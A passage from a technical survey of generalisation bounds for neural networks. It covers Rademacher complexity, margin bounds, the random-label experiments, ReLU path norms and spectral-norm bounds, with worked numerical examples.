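R(F) = average of the largest value of |s₁f(x₁) + … + s_n f(x_n)| / n over all f in F

where the average is over both the signs and the training inputs. Gaussian complexity, G(F), uses independent standard normal numbers instead of signs. If a class with outputs ±1 can match every pattern of signs, its Rademacher complexity is 1. For the classes in this section it shrinks as 1/√n.

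For example, a class might consist of two functions, f and g, evaluated on two training inputs. The function f outputs 1 on both inputs, while g outputs 1 on the first and −1 on the second.

| Signs | Correlation with f | Correlation with g | Larger value | Larger absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −, + | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −, − | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
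| Average | | | 1/2 | 1 |

The Rademacher complexity is therefore 1 by the definition above, which is also Koltchinskii and Panchenko's. Bartlett and Mendelson divide by n/2 instead of n, so their value is 2. The University of Notre Dame's course notes, *Theory of Neural Networks*, follow a common later convention that omits the absolute value, which gives 1/2. The Gaussian complexity of the same class is √(2/π), or about 0.80, but the preprint of 2000 includes an extra factor of 2√π in its definition, which would give 2.83. Constants from different papers can be compared only after converting them to the same definition.

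Unlike the VC dimension, these quantities depend on the distribution of the inputs, so they can be smaller on easy data. For functions with bounded outputs, Bartlett and Mendelson show that one sample and one draw of the signs are enough for a good estimate. Computing it requires finding the function that best fits the random signs, which is a hard optimisation problem for neural networks, so they derive upper bounds from the way a network is built.

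### The margin bound

For two classes, Bartlett and Mendelson state the following bound, here with R defined as above. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in F satisfies

true error ≤ average ramp loss + 4R(F)/γ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The ramp loss is a continuous substitute for counting mistakes. It is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin γ, and stays at 0 beyond that, so an example that narrowly misses the margin adds only a little to the total. With γ = 0.5, the margins 3, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5 have ramp losses of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Their average is 0.4, between the training error of 0.2 and the margin error of 0.6. The average ramp loss always lies between these two errors, so a bound on its expected value also bounds the true error.

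Let D be the largest amount, over all functions in the class, by which the expected ramp loss exceeds its training average. Changing one of the n training examples changes D by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions that change only slightly when one example changes. It shows that D is unlikely to exceed its expected value by more than the confidence term.

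The proof bounds the expected value of D by symmetrisation, which uses a second sample, as Bartlett's proof did. The expected ramp loss is the average loss over all possible second samples, so the expected value of D is at most the expected largest difference between the two samples' average losses. Swapping the two samples' i-th examples reverses the sign of the difference between their losses. Both examples come from the same distribution, so the swap does not change the expected value, and the proof can attach a random sign to every difference. Separating the two samples then gives a bound of twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses.

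The last step relates the complexity of the ramp losses to that of F. The contraction inequality of Ledoux and Talagrand states that if a function has Lipschitz constant K and maps 0 to 0, applying it to every output multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 2K. When all the signs but one are held fixed, averaging over the remaining sign involves a pair of functions, one chosen for plus and one for minus, and only the difference between their outputs on that example matters. The Lipschitz function enlarges this difference by at most a factor of K. Repeating the argument for each example gives the factor K, and the absolute value in the definition of Rademacher complexity accounts for the extra factor of 2. The ramp has Lipschitz constant 1/γ, and subtracting 1 from it makes it map 0 to 0. The labels do not affect the complexity, because multiplying a random sign by ±1 does not change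 its distribution. Symmetrisation and contraction together give 2 × (2/γ) × R(F).

The linear bound quoted earlier follows quickly. If the weight vector has length at most V, the largest correlation between the linear function's outputs and the random signs is V/n times the length of the signed sum of the inputs. That length is at most B√n on average, so R(F) ≤ VB/√n and the complexity term is 4VB/(γ√n).

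Koltchinskii and Panchenko make the bound hold for every γ between 0 and 1 at once by applying it at γ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This changes the constant 4 to 8 and adds a term √(ln log₂(2/γ)/n), which is only 0.006 for γ = 0.01 and n = 60,000. They also construct a class for which the bound fails if 1/γ is replaced by any function that grows more slowly, so the dependence on γ cannot be improved in general. Their version for M classes multiplies the complexity term by M(2M − 1), which is 190 for the ten digits.

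### Weighted sums and activations

A network alternates weighted sums with activations, so we can bound its complexity by tracking how each operation changes R. Consider a weighted sum w₁f₁ + … + w_N f_N of functions from F, whose absolute weights add up to at most A. Its correlation with the signs is the same weighted sum of the functions' correlations, so its absolute value is at most A times the largest absolute value among them. The class of all such sums therefore has complexity exactly A·R(F), however large N is. With A = 1, taking the convex hull of a class, the set of all its weighted averages, leaves the complexity unchanged. This calculation replaces Maurey's lemma and the covering numbers used in Bartlett's proof.

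For boosting, it follows that a vote of any number of base classifiers has the same complexity as the base class. If the base class has VC dimension k, the penalty is at most a constant times √(k/n)/γ, without the logarithmic factor in the bound of Schapire and colleagues. Koltchinskii and Panchenko proved faster rates when the base class is simple. For k = 2 and a vote with no training errors, their bound falls as 1/(nm)^(2/3), where m is the smallest training margin, whereas the earlier bound falls as 1/(m√n). The proof does not supply a usable constant, but setting it to 1 worked well in their experiments with AdaBoost, where the bounds held even at rates faster than the theory allows. Koltchinskii and Panchenko suggested that AdaBoost's votes might come from a small part of the convex hull, in which case margins would only partly explain how well it generalises.

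By contraction, an activation with Lipschitz constant ρ that maps 0 to 0 multiplies the complexity by at most 2ρ. If each unit's weights have ℓ1 norm at most A, a complete layer therefore multiplies it by at most 2ρA. Koltchinskii and Panchenko also let each unit take inputs from any earlier layer. The class at each layer then includes the class below, whose complexity must be added, so the factor becomes 2ρA + 1.

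Repeating this over L layers gives their Theorem 7. They state it with Gaussian complexity, for which Slepian's lemma, a comparison theorem for Gaussian variables, does the work of contraction. Let H be the class of functions feeding the first layer, and let A_j be the norm limit in layer j. With probability at least 1 − e^(−2t²), every network and every γ between 0 and 1 satisfy

true error ≤ average ramp loss + (1/γ)·[2√π·(2ρA₁ + 1)⋯(2ρA_L + 1)·G(H) + (t + 4√2)/√n]

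If H consists of the d input coordinates, each at most B in absolute value, its complexity is at most B√(2 ln(2d)/n). The University of Oxford's *Rademacher Complexity. Examples* derives this standard estimate, which grows with the input dimension only as √(ln(2d)). The version published in 2002 has a slightly larger constant in front of the product, but its confidence term no longer grows with 1/γ.

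If each layer receives inputs only from the layer directly below, the "+1" disappears. The factor 2 disappears for odd activations such as tanh, which satisfy σ(−z) = −σ(z), because the class of unit outputs then contains the negative of each of its functions and the absolute value makes no difference. If both conditions hold, the product is (ρA)^L.

Bartlett and Mendelson's Theorem 18 covers the two-layer case without an activation at the output. If the absolute output weights sum to at most 1 and the absolute weights of each hidden unit sum to at most A, the Gaussian complexity is at most a constant times ρAB√(ln d/n). Allowing the absolute output weights to sum to at most A multiplies this bound by A. The penalty therefore grows as A²/γ, compared with A³/γ² in Bartlett's theorem. Theorem 18 has a small flaw as printed. It uses the largest distance between two coordinates' lists of training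 values in place of B√n. This distance is zero when all coordinates are equal, even though the class still contains functions that correlate with the noise. The Oxford estimate avoids the problem because it depends on the size of the coordinates.

### How much the new bound saves

Rademacher complexity has no scale parameter, so the losses that compounded in Bartlett's proof disappear and γ enters only once, at the end. Koltchinskii and Panchenko summarise the improvement as replacing (ρA)^(L(L+1)/2)/γ^L with (ρA)^L/γ. The table gives both values for ρA = 4 and γ = 0.5, omitting constants, logarithms and input sizes. The penalty is each expression divided by √n, so a penalty of 0.1 requires n to be 100 times the square of the expression.

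| Layers L | Bartlett | Koltchinskii and Panchenko | Examples needed, Bartlett | Examples needed, Koltchinskii and Panchenko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 256 | 32 | 6.6 million | 102,400 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 128 | 107 billion | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2,048 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 419 million |

At three layers, the new bound needs about 65,000 times fewer examples, but this comparison omits substantial constants. With the full factor 2ρA + 1 = 9 per layer, the three-layer expression is 1,458 instead of 128, and the requirement rises from 1.6 million examples to 213 million. Even in the most favourable case, with an odd activation and strict layering, including the 4 from the margin bound and the input term for 784 pixels with B = 1 gives a requirement of about 390 million examples. With the 60,000 images of MNIST, the penalty in that case would be about 8, so the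 bound is vacuous.

### Weight limits chosen after training

These theorems fix the weight limits in advance. Koltchinskii and Panchenko remove this restriction as Bartlett did, by dividing the permitted failure probability among a sequence of limits, but they use a separate sequence for each layer and double the limit at each step. If W_j is the largest per-unit ℓ1 norm in layer j of the trained network, rounding it up to the next limit at most doubles it, so the factor for that layer becomes 4ρW_j + 1. The bound also gains a small term that grows with the number of layers and, very slowly, with the norms. The depth doesn't have to be fixed in advance either.

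For three layers with ρW_j = 4, the product rises from 9³ = 729 to 17³ = 4,913. This 6.7-fold increase requires about 45 times as many examples, though a finer grid of limits would make the increase smaller. The bound can also be used for training, by choosing the network that minimises it. Koltchinskii and Panchenko prove that the true error of this network is close to the best available trade-off between error and complexity. Unlike weight decay, their penalty multiplies the norms of the layers.

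### What remained exponential in depth

The exponent of A now grows in proportion to L instead of L², but the bound is still exponential in depth. For tanh, ρ is 1, so (ρA)^L grows exponentially with depth whenever A exceeds 1, and reaches 1,024 with A = 2 and ten layers. Some of this growth reflects what such networks can compute, since a chain of ten tanh units, each with an incoming weight of 2, has a slope of 1,024 at zero. For activations that are not odd, the bound has an extra factor of 2 per layer, which multiplies it by another 1,024 over ten layers. Later work removed this extra factor, showing that it came from the proof technique. The University of Washington still taught the bound with the factor (2ρA)^L in 2025, and warned that such bounds rarely fall below 1 for real networks.

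The new proofs leave A's dependence on width unchanged. With weights of size 1/√h, A grows as √h, so the product over L layers grows as h^(L/2). The new proofs also remove the need for bounded activations. Both papers state their network theorems for activations with values between −1 and 1, but the calculation for weighted sums and the contraction inequality use only the activation's Lipschitz constant and its value at zero, so the same layer-by-layer argument applies to the ReLU.

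## ReLU networks and the choice of norm, 2014 to 2017

Two sets of experiments, in 2014 and 2016, showed that the size of a ReLU network is a poor predictor of its test error. They renewed interest in bounds based on weights and in the question of which norm these bounds should use.

### Wider networks and random labels

For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and varied the width h. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and reduced every image to 100 pixels. They trained the networks to convergence with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples, and used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

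On MNIST, with 50,000 training examples, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Such a network has 32 × (100 + 10) = 3,520 weights. The test error kept falling as more units were added, although it should have risen if width controlled capacity. It did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the examples, which happens at 455 units.

To test whether wider networks do better only because they represent the true labels better, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units on MNIST and replaced every label in the data with its prediction. Four units were then enough to produce the labels exactly, but the test error still fell as the width grew, including when they changed 5 per cent of the new labels at random. They suggested that training favours solutions with some kind of low complexity, perhaps a small norm, and that wider networks allow solutions with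 a smaller norm. Networks with linear activations are a precedent. They multiply the input by W₂W₁, and limiting the Frobenius norms of the two matrices ensures generalisation at any width.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and left the training settings unchanged. The table gives percentage accuracies for networks trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image.

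| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels.

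Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs in d dimensions. All n hidden units share the same d incoming weights, which project the inputs onto a line. Each unit has a threshold just below a different projected input, so the first unit is active on all n inputs, the second on all but the lowest, and so on. We can then choose the output weights in the same order, each setting the output for one more input without changing the earlier outputs. For the CIFAR-10 images, which they cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, far fewer than any network in the table.

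### What random labels rule out

With ten classes and random labels, every classifier has a true error of 90 per cent. The Inception network therefore has a generalisation gap of about 0.90 on random labels and 0.14 on true ones, with the same architecture, sample size and training settings. A bound that depends only on these has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 0.90 and cannot explain a gap of 0.14.

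This excludes explanations based on the capacity of the whole class of networks. If a class can fit random signs perfectly, its VC dimension is at least n and its Rademacher complexity is close to 1. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) puts the argument another way: if training effectively chose from a simple class, the high true error on random labels would have to show up in the training error too. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result of training, does not depend on the labels either, so the same objection applies to it.

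The experiments do not rule out bounds that depend on the trained network. Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, describes the general approach. A complexity measure, such as a product of norms, assigns each network a value, and the bound for a trained network uses the capacity of only those networks whose value is no larger than its own. This smaller class may be unable to fit random labels with a comparable margin, even though the whole class can.

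Weight decay did not stop the Inception and fully connected networks from fitting random labels, although AlexNet failed to converge with it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for a small generalisation gap. They also doubted that norms explain generalisation, since the norm alone can rank two models wrongly. In one of their examples, a linear model on fixed features of the MNIST digits had a weight norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent. After a change of preprocessing, the norm rose to 390 but the error halved.

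They also set aside Bartlett's 1998 theorem because it does not cover ReLU networks, although the Rademacher arguments of 2002 do.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

Multiplying one layer's weights by c > 0 and dividing the next layer's by c leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, because the ReLU σ satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z). For example, a two-layer network might have two hidden units with incoming weights (3, 4) and (0, 5) and output weights 2 and −1. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units output 7 and 5, and the network outputs 2 × 7 − 5 = 9. With c = 10, the hidden units output 70 and 50 and the output weights become 0.2 and −0.1, so the network still outputs 9.

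The same operation works for a single unit if we multiply its incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. The table compares three versions of the network that all compute the same function.

| Measure | Original | First layer × 10, output layer ÷ 10 | Same change, first hidden unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 55 | 5,000.05 | 2,526.04 |
| Product of the layers' Frobenius norms | 15.8 | 15.8 | 51.2 |
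| Product of the layers' largest per-unit ℓ1 norms | 21 | 21 | 84 |

Rescaling a single unit can therefore change a product of layer norms, although rescaling whole layers cannot.

Rescaling also clarifies what weight decay does. Suppose a hidden unit has an incoming weight vector of length a and an outgoing weight v. Since a² + v² is at least 2a|v|, and rescaling can make the two equal, the smallest sum of squares that rescaling can reach is twice the sum of a|v| over the hidden units. In the example this is 2 × (5 × 2 + 5 × 1) = 30. Neyshabur and colleagues used this argument to show that weight decay in a two-layer ReLU network is equivalent to penalising the absolute values of the output weights while limiting each hidden unit's incoming weight vector to length 1. Weight decay is therefore closer to Bartlett's ℓ1 norm than it looks, at least in the output layer.

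### Group norms and the factor 2^(L−1)

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, treated many weight measures together using a group norm with two exponents, p and q, each at least 1. Each unit in a layer has an ℓ_p norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, each raised to the power p. The group norm is the ℓ_q norm of these per-unit values, or the largest of them when q is infinite. With p = q = 2 it is the Frobenius norm, and with p = 1 and q = ∞ it is the largest per-unit ℓ1 norm.

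Let P be an upper limit on the product of the layers' group norms. Theorem 1 bounds the Rademacher complexity of all ReLU networks with L layers and width h that respect this limit:

R(F) ≤ P · 2^(L−1) · h^(κ(L−1)) · R_lin, where κ = max(0, 1 − 1/p − 1/q)

R_lin is the complexity of linear functions whose weight vector has ℓ_p norm at most 1. For p = 2 it is at most B/√n.

The proof removes one layer at a time. Each activation contributes a factor of 2 by contraction, as in the bounds of 2002. The power of h comes from choosing the weights of a whole layer at once, under a limit on their group norm, to maximise correlation with the random signs. If 1/p + 1/q is at least 1, putting all the weight on a single unit achieves the maximum, so the width does not matter. Otherwise, spreading the weight over many units gives a higher correlation.

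| Norm limited in each layer | p | q | 1/p + 1/q | Factor per extra layer from width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (2,1) norm | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest per-unit ℓ1 norm | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 1 |
| Largest per-unit Euclidean norm | 2 | ∞ | 0.5 | √h |

A simple network explains the last row. All h hidden units have the same incoming weight vector of length 1, and the output unit gives each of them a weight of 1/√h. Every unit's incoming weight vector has a Euclidean norm of 1, so the product of the largest per-unit norms is 1, but the output is h × 1/√h = √h times the output of a single hidden unit. The product of the Frobenius norms grows by the same factor of √h, because the hidden layer's weight matrix has h rows of length 1.

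The result for the Frobenius norm was important because weight decay limits the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms. The bound is still large, however. An identity matrix of width 100 already has a Frobenius norm of 10. For three layers with this norm, B = 1 and n = 60,000, the bound on the complexity is 1,000 × 4/√60,000, or about 16, before we divide by the margin.

### A construction that shatters 2^d points

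To show that the power of the width is necessary when 1/p + 1/q is below 1, Neyshabur and colleagues built networks that shatter all n = 2^d inputs whose coordinates are +1 or −1. The first layer has one unit for each point, with that point as its weight vector. The weighted sum is d when the input matches the point and at most d − 2 otherwise. With a threshold of d − 1, which their description leaves implicit, the unit outputs 1 on its own point and 0 on all others. An output unit with a weight of +1 or −1 on each first-layer unit can produce any labelling with a margin of 1.

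For d = 10 there are 1,024 points. Each first-layer unit has a Euclidean norm of √(10 + 81) ≈ 9.5, counting its threshold as a weight, and the output unit has a norm of √1,024 = 32. The product of the largest per-unit Euclidean norms is therefore about 305.

A third layer can be added without changing the function. The new network replaces the output unit with h ReLU units, half of which compute the old output and half its negative, and a new output unit combines them with weights of 2/h and −2/h. (The original proof uses h identical copies, but a ReLU would then turn every negative output into zero.) Each unit in the second layer still has a norm of 32, however large h is, while the new output unit has a norm of only 2/√h. The product is therefore about 610/√h, which is 6.1 at a width of 10,000 and 0.61 at a width of one million.

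A wide enough network can therefore shatter the same points with as small a product as we like. The same holds for any larger set of this kind, so limiting per-unit Euclidean norms alone cannot guarantee generalisation for networks with three or more layers. In general, each layer beyond the second reduces the product by a factor of h^κ, up to a constant. The exponent of h is κ(L − 2) in this lower bound and κ(L − 1) in the theorem, so the theorem's dependence on width is nearly the best possible.

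### Why limiting the total weight leaves an exponential in depth

Weight decay limits the sum of the squared weights. For ReLU networks, this sum is closely related to the product of the layers' norms, because we can rescale the layers until they all have the same norm. If a network has L layers and the product of their Frobenius norms is P, each rescaled layer has a norm of P^(1/L), and the sum of squares is L·P^(2/L). For a fixed P, this sum can fall steeply as L grows.

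The shattering network shows the effect. Its two-layer form has Frobenius norms of about 305 and 32. Their product is about 9,770, so the smallest sum of squares we can reach by rescaling the layers is about 19,500. We can extend the network to ten layers by passing the output upwards through two units per layer, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. The product rises to about 221,000, but the smallest sum of squares falls to 10 × 221,000^(1/5), or about 117. The ten-layer network still produces every labelling of the 1,024 points with a margin of 1.

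Conversely, if every layer has norm s, the product is s^L. The construction shows that the required number of examples grows at least roughly as the square root of the product, so for a fixed s above a small constant it grows exponentially with depth. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that the same holds even when the limit applies to the sum of all absolute weights, the strictest norm in the table above. This does not prove that the factor 2^(L−1), which multiplies the product P in Theorem 1, is necessary. They left open whether a bound for ReLU networks could avoid that factor, but showed that removing it would need a different proof, because a ReLU layer whose per-unit ℓ1 norms are at most 1 can still increase the complexity of a class.

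### The path norm

A product of layer norms can be large because of weights that hardly affect the output, such as huge weights into a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. To avoid this, Neyshabur and colleagues proposed the ℓ_p path norm. A path runs from one input to an output through one unit in each hidden layer, and its value is the product of the weights along it. The path norm is the ℓ_p norm of the list of all path values.

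The small network from the rescaling example has four paths. The two through the first hidden unit have values 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 2 = 8, and the two through the second have values 0 and 5 × (−1) = −5. The ℓ1 path norm is the sum of their absolute values, 6 + 8 + 0 + 5 = 19. This norm is the same for all three versions of the network, because each path through a rescaled unit contains one weight multiplied by c and one divided by c.

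The product of the largest per-unit ℓ1 norms was 21 for the original weights. To reduce it, rescale each hidden unit so that its incoming weights have an ℓ1 norm of 1. The incoming weights become (3/7, 4/7) and (0, 1), the output weights become 14 and −5, and the product is 1 × 19 = 19. This holds in general for layered networks: the path norm is the smallest product of largest per-unit norms that rescaling can achieve. A bound in terms of per-unit norms therefore gives one in terms of path norms. For the ℓ1 path norm φ, with inputs whose coordinates are at most B in absolute value, it is

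R(F) ≤ 2^(L−1) · φ · 2√(ln(2d)/n) · B

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but we can compute the ℓ1 path norm without listing them. If we replace every weight with its absolute value and set every input to 1, the network outputs the norm. In the example, the hidden units then output 7 and 5, and the network outputs 2 × 7 + 5 = 19.

One weakness of the path norm is that it does not favour networks that reuse features. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that if the width is unlimited, any function that a ReLU network computes can be computed with the smallest possible path norm by a network in which each hidden unit feeds only one unit above it. Much of the appeal of deep networks is that many later units can share the features computed by earlier ones.

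In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) used the path norm to modify training. Ordinary gradient descent can behave very differently on two rescaled versions of the same network, whereas Path-SGD makes equivalent updates to both. They tested it on four image collections, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units. Badly balanced starting weights greatly harmed ordinary training but made no difference to Path-SGD. With balanced weights, Path-SGD sometimes reached a considerably lower test error, though it did slightly worse on CIFAR-100. These results support using the path norm's geometry for training, but they do not test the size of the bound.

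### Later forms of the path norm

Path values are not independent. A network with three inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs has six paths, but four of their values determine the other two. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, found that the path-norm bound followed the generalisation gap well in small networks, but less well as width and depth increased. They replaced the path norm with a norm computed from an independent set of paths, which followed the gap more consistently. Their theorem still contains a factor of (4h)^((L−1)/2).

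In 2019, Barron and Klusowski replaced the exponential factor 2^L in the path-norm bound with √L, as Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir had done for products of norms. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended the result to networks with biases, several outputs, connections that skip layers, and pooling units, which for example pass on the largest of their inputs. This allowed them to evaluate the bound for ResNet18, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The bound would be informative if the ℓ1 path norm divided by the margin were at most about 10, but the path norm was 1.3 × 10³⁰, and no choice of margin made the ratio small enough. Repeatedly removing small weights and retraining reduced the path norm to about 10¹⁷. The corresponding product of layer norms is always at least as large as the path norm, so it gives no better a result for this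 network.

The ℓ2 path norm of the same network was only 250. The lower bound for per-unit Euclidean norms rules out a width-free guarantee based on the ℓ2 path norm alone, but Gonon and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that use it in some other way.

Recent work uses paths mainly to remove the effect of rescaling from other methods. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) does this for PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to networks with randomly drawn weights. These bounds depend on how far the distribution of the weights after training diverges from one fixed beforehand. Rescaling can make this divergence arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. Choosing the best rescaling typically made the divergence about four times smaller and halved the bound, which brought some vacuous bounds below 1. *Path-conditioned training* (2026)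 uses path values to choose a good rescaling for training, without listing the paths, of which ResNet18 has about 10⁵³.

The path norm remains a practical measure of complexity for two-layer networks. *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) proves error bounds for networks trained with a path-norm penalty. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) replace each hidden unit's weights in the path norm with their change since the start of training. They obtain bounds below 1 for networks with far more weights than training examples.

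## Bounds from spectral norms, 2017 and after

The 2015 bounds multiply one norm per layer. If these are Frobenius norms, the product grows with width even when the layers only copy their input. In 2017, Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound that multiplies only the spectral norms, which equal 1 for such layers. The layers' (2,1) norms also appear in the bound, but in a sum rather than a product.

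### The theorem and spectral complexity

The theorem covers networks whose activations map 0 to 0, as the ReLU does. Let ‖W_i‖ be the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix and ρ_i the Lipschitz constant of its activation. Each layer also has a reference matrix M_i of the same shape as W_i, which one must choose before seeing the data. The simplest choice is a matrix of zeros. Define the ratio

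r_i = ((2,1) norm of W_i − M_i) / ‖W_i‖

The spectral complexity of the network is then

R = (ρ₁‖W₁‖ ⋯ ρ_L‖W_L‖) × (r₁^(2/3) + … + r_L^(2/3))^(3/2)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy, up to constants and further logarithms,

true error ≤ margin error at γ + R‖X‖·ln(h)/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

As before, ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs, and is at most B√n. Here h is the largest of the layer widths and the input dimension.

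The first factor of R is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The network can include max-pooling layers, which output the largest number in each of several groups. Such a layer has Lipschitz constant 1 if the groups do not overlap, and at most √m if each number belongs to at most m groups.

The second factor is a correction that depends on how each layer spreads its weight over its units. When the reference matrices are zero, r_i is 1 if only one unit in the layer has non-zero weights, √h if h units all have the same weights, and h, the largest possible value, if the weight matrix is the h × h identity. If every layer has the same ratio r, the correction is L^(3/2)·r, or about 32r for ten layers.

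The theorem measures how far each layer's weights are from a reference matrix. Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix as the reference for residual networks, because each layer adds its result to its own input and so may stay close to the identity. If all the reference matrices are zero, R stays the same when one layer's weights are multiplied by a positive factor and another's are divided by it, but R can change with nonzero references because they are not rescaled with the weights.

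### Two networks that compute the same function

Consider two ReLU networks with three layers, 100 inputs, width 100 and one output. In both, the last layer's weights are (1, 0, …, 0). The first network has identity matrices in its other two layers. In the second, each of these layers has a single non-zero entry, a 1 in the top left corner. Both networks output max(0, x₁), where x₁ is the first input coordinate, and every layer in both has spectral norm 1. With zero references, their spectral complexities are

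identity layers: (100^(2/3) + 100^(2/3) + 1)^(3/2) ≈ 293

single-entry layers: (1 + 1 + 1)^(3/2) ≈ 5.2

Ignoring logarithms and constants, the penalties are about 1.2 and 0.02 when B = γ = 1 and n = 60,000. The bound is therefore vacuous for one network and small for the other, although both compute the same function. The difference comes from the 99 units in each identity layer that copy numbers that don't affect the output.

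Using identity references for the first two layers reduces the first network's complexity from 293 to 1 and its penalty to 0.004. The same references raise the second network's complexity from 5.2 to about 290, because its layers are far from the identity. We can cover both cases by dividing δ between the two sets of references and using the smaller bound.

These figures omit a large constant. When the norm limits are fixed in advance, the published proof multiplies R‖X‖/(γn) by 72·ln(2h)·ln(n), which is about 4,200 in this example. The penalty is then 17 even for a network with R = 1. The version that holds for all norms at once doubles the constant and adds 1/L to every norm. Its confidence term also contains logarithms of every layer's norms, so it grows slowly with depth. For the network with identity layers and zero references, the confidence term is only 0.07 at δ = 0.05.

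### Covering one layer

Like Bartlett's 1996 proof, this proof uses a finite set of representatives, chosen so that every network in the class is close to at least one of them on the training inputs. It begins with a single layer. The n inputs to the layer are the rows of a matrix X. The layer multiplies them by its weight matrix W to give XWᵀ, which has one row per example and one column per unit.

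The proof treats this product as a weighted sum of simple matrices, each with a single non-zero column. The column holds one input feature's values on the n examples, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by +1 or −1, and its position corresponds to the unit that receives the feature. With d features and h units, there are 2dh such matrices.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the coefficients belonging to one unit have absolute values that add up to at most the Euclidean length of its weight vector times ‖X‖. If the layer's (2,1) norm is at most b, all the coefficients together therefore add up to at most b‖X‖. Maurey's lemma, which replaces a long weighted sum with a short average, then gives an approximation within a distance ε from about q = b²‖X‖²/ε² simple matrices. At most (2dh)^q such averages exist, so

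ln(covering number of the layer) ≤ (b²‖X‖²/ε²)·ln(2dh)

where the fraction is rounded up to a whole number.

The two example networks show how much the (2,1) norm matters. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and we allow a root-mean-square error of 0.5 per example. The average must then contain 40,000 simple matrices, chosen with repetition from the 20,000 available, if b = 100, the limit that an identity layer needs, but only four if b = 1.

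The (2,1) norm is usable because the lemma covers the whole layer at once. The same lemma with a limit on the Frobenius norm has an extra factor of h in the logarithm of the covering number. The reference matrices also enter at this step. Since XWᵀ = XMᵀ + X(W − M)ᵀ and XMᵀ is fixed once X is, shifting a cover of X(W − M)ᵀ by XMᵀ gives a cover of XWᵀ of the same size.

### From one layer to the whole network

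The construction then applies the activation to each member of the first layer's cover and uses the result as an input to the second layer. Each of these inputs gets its own cover of the second layer's outputs, and the process repeats up to the last layer. The number of representatives is the product of the sizes of the layers' covers, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

An approximation error at one layer grows by at most the product of the later layers' spectral norms and Lipschitz constants before it reaches the output. The inputs to that layer have grown by at most the corresponding product over the earlier layers. Each layer's contribution therefore contains every spectral norm except its own, so r_i has ‖W_i‖ in the denominator.

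The proof can divide the total error ε among the layers in any way. If layer i receives a share a_i, the logarithm of the covering number is at most

(‖X‖²/ε²) × (ρ₁²‖W₁‖² ⋯ ρ_L²‖W_L‖²) × (r₁²/a₁² + … + r_L²/a_L²) × ln(2h²)

where the norms now stand for their upper limits. The shares must add up to 1, and the sum is smallest when a_i is proportional to r_i^(2/3). It then equals (r₁^(2/3) + … + r_L^(2/3))³, and its square root is the correction factor in R. In the network with identity layers, each identity layer receives 49 per cent of the error and the output layer 2 per cent.

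This construction avoids the high powers of 1/γ in Bartlett's original theorem. In his proof, each hidden unit in a short average could have its own version of the layers below, so every layer multiplied the logarithm of the covering number by A²/γ². Here all units in a layer share the same approximated inputs, so the logarithms add and 1/ε² appears only once. But the new bound depends on the logarithm of the width, because the proof counts the simple matrices.

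### Dudley's integral

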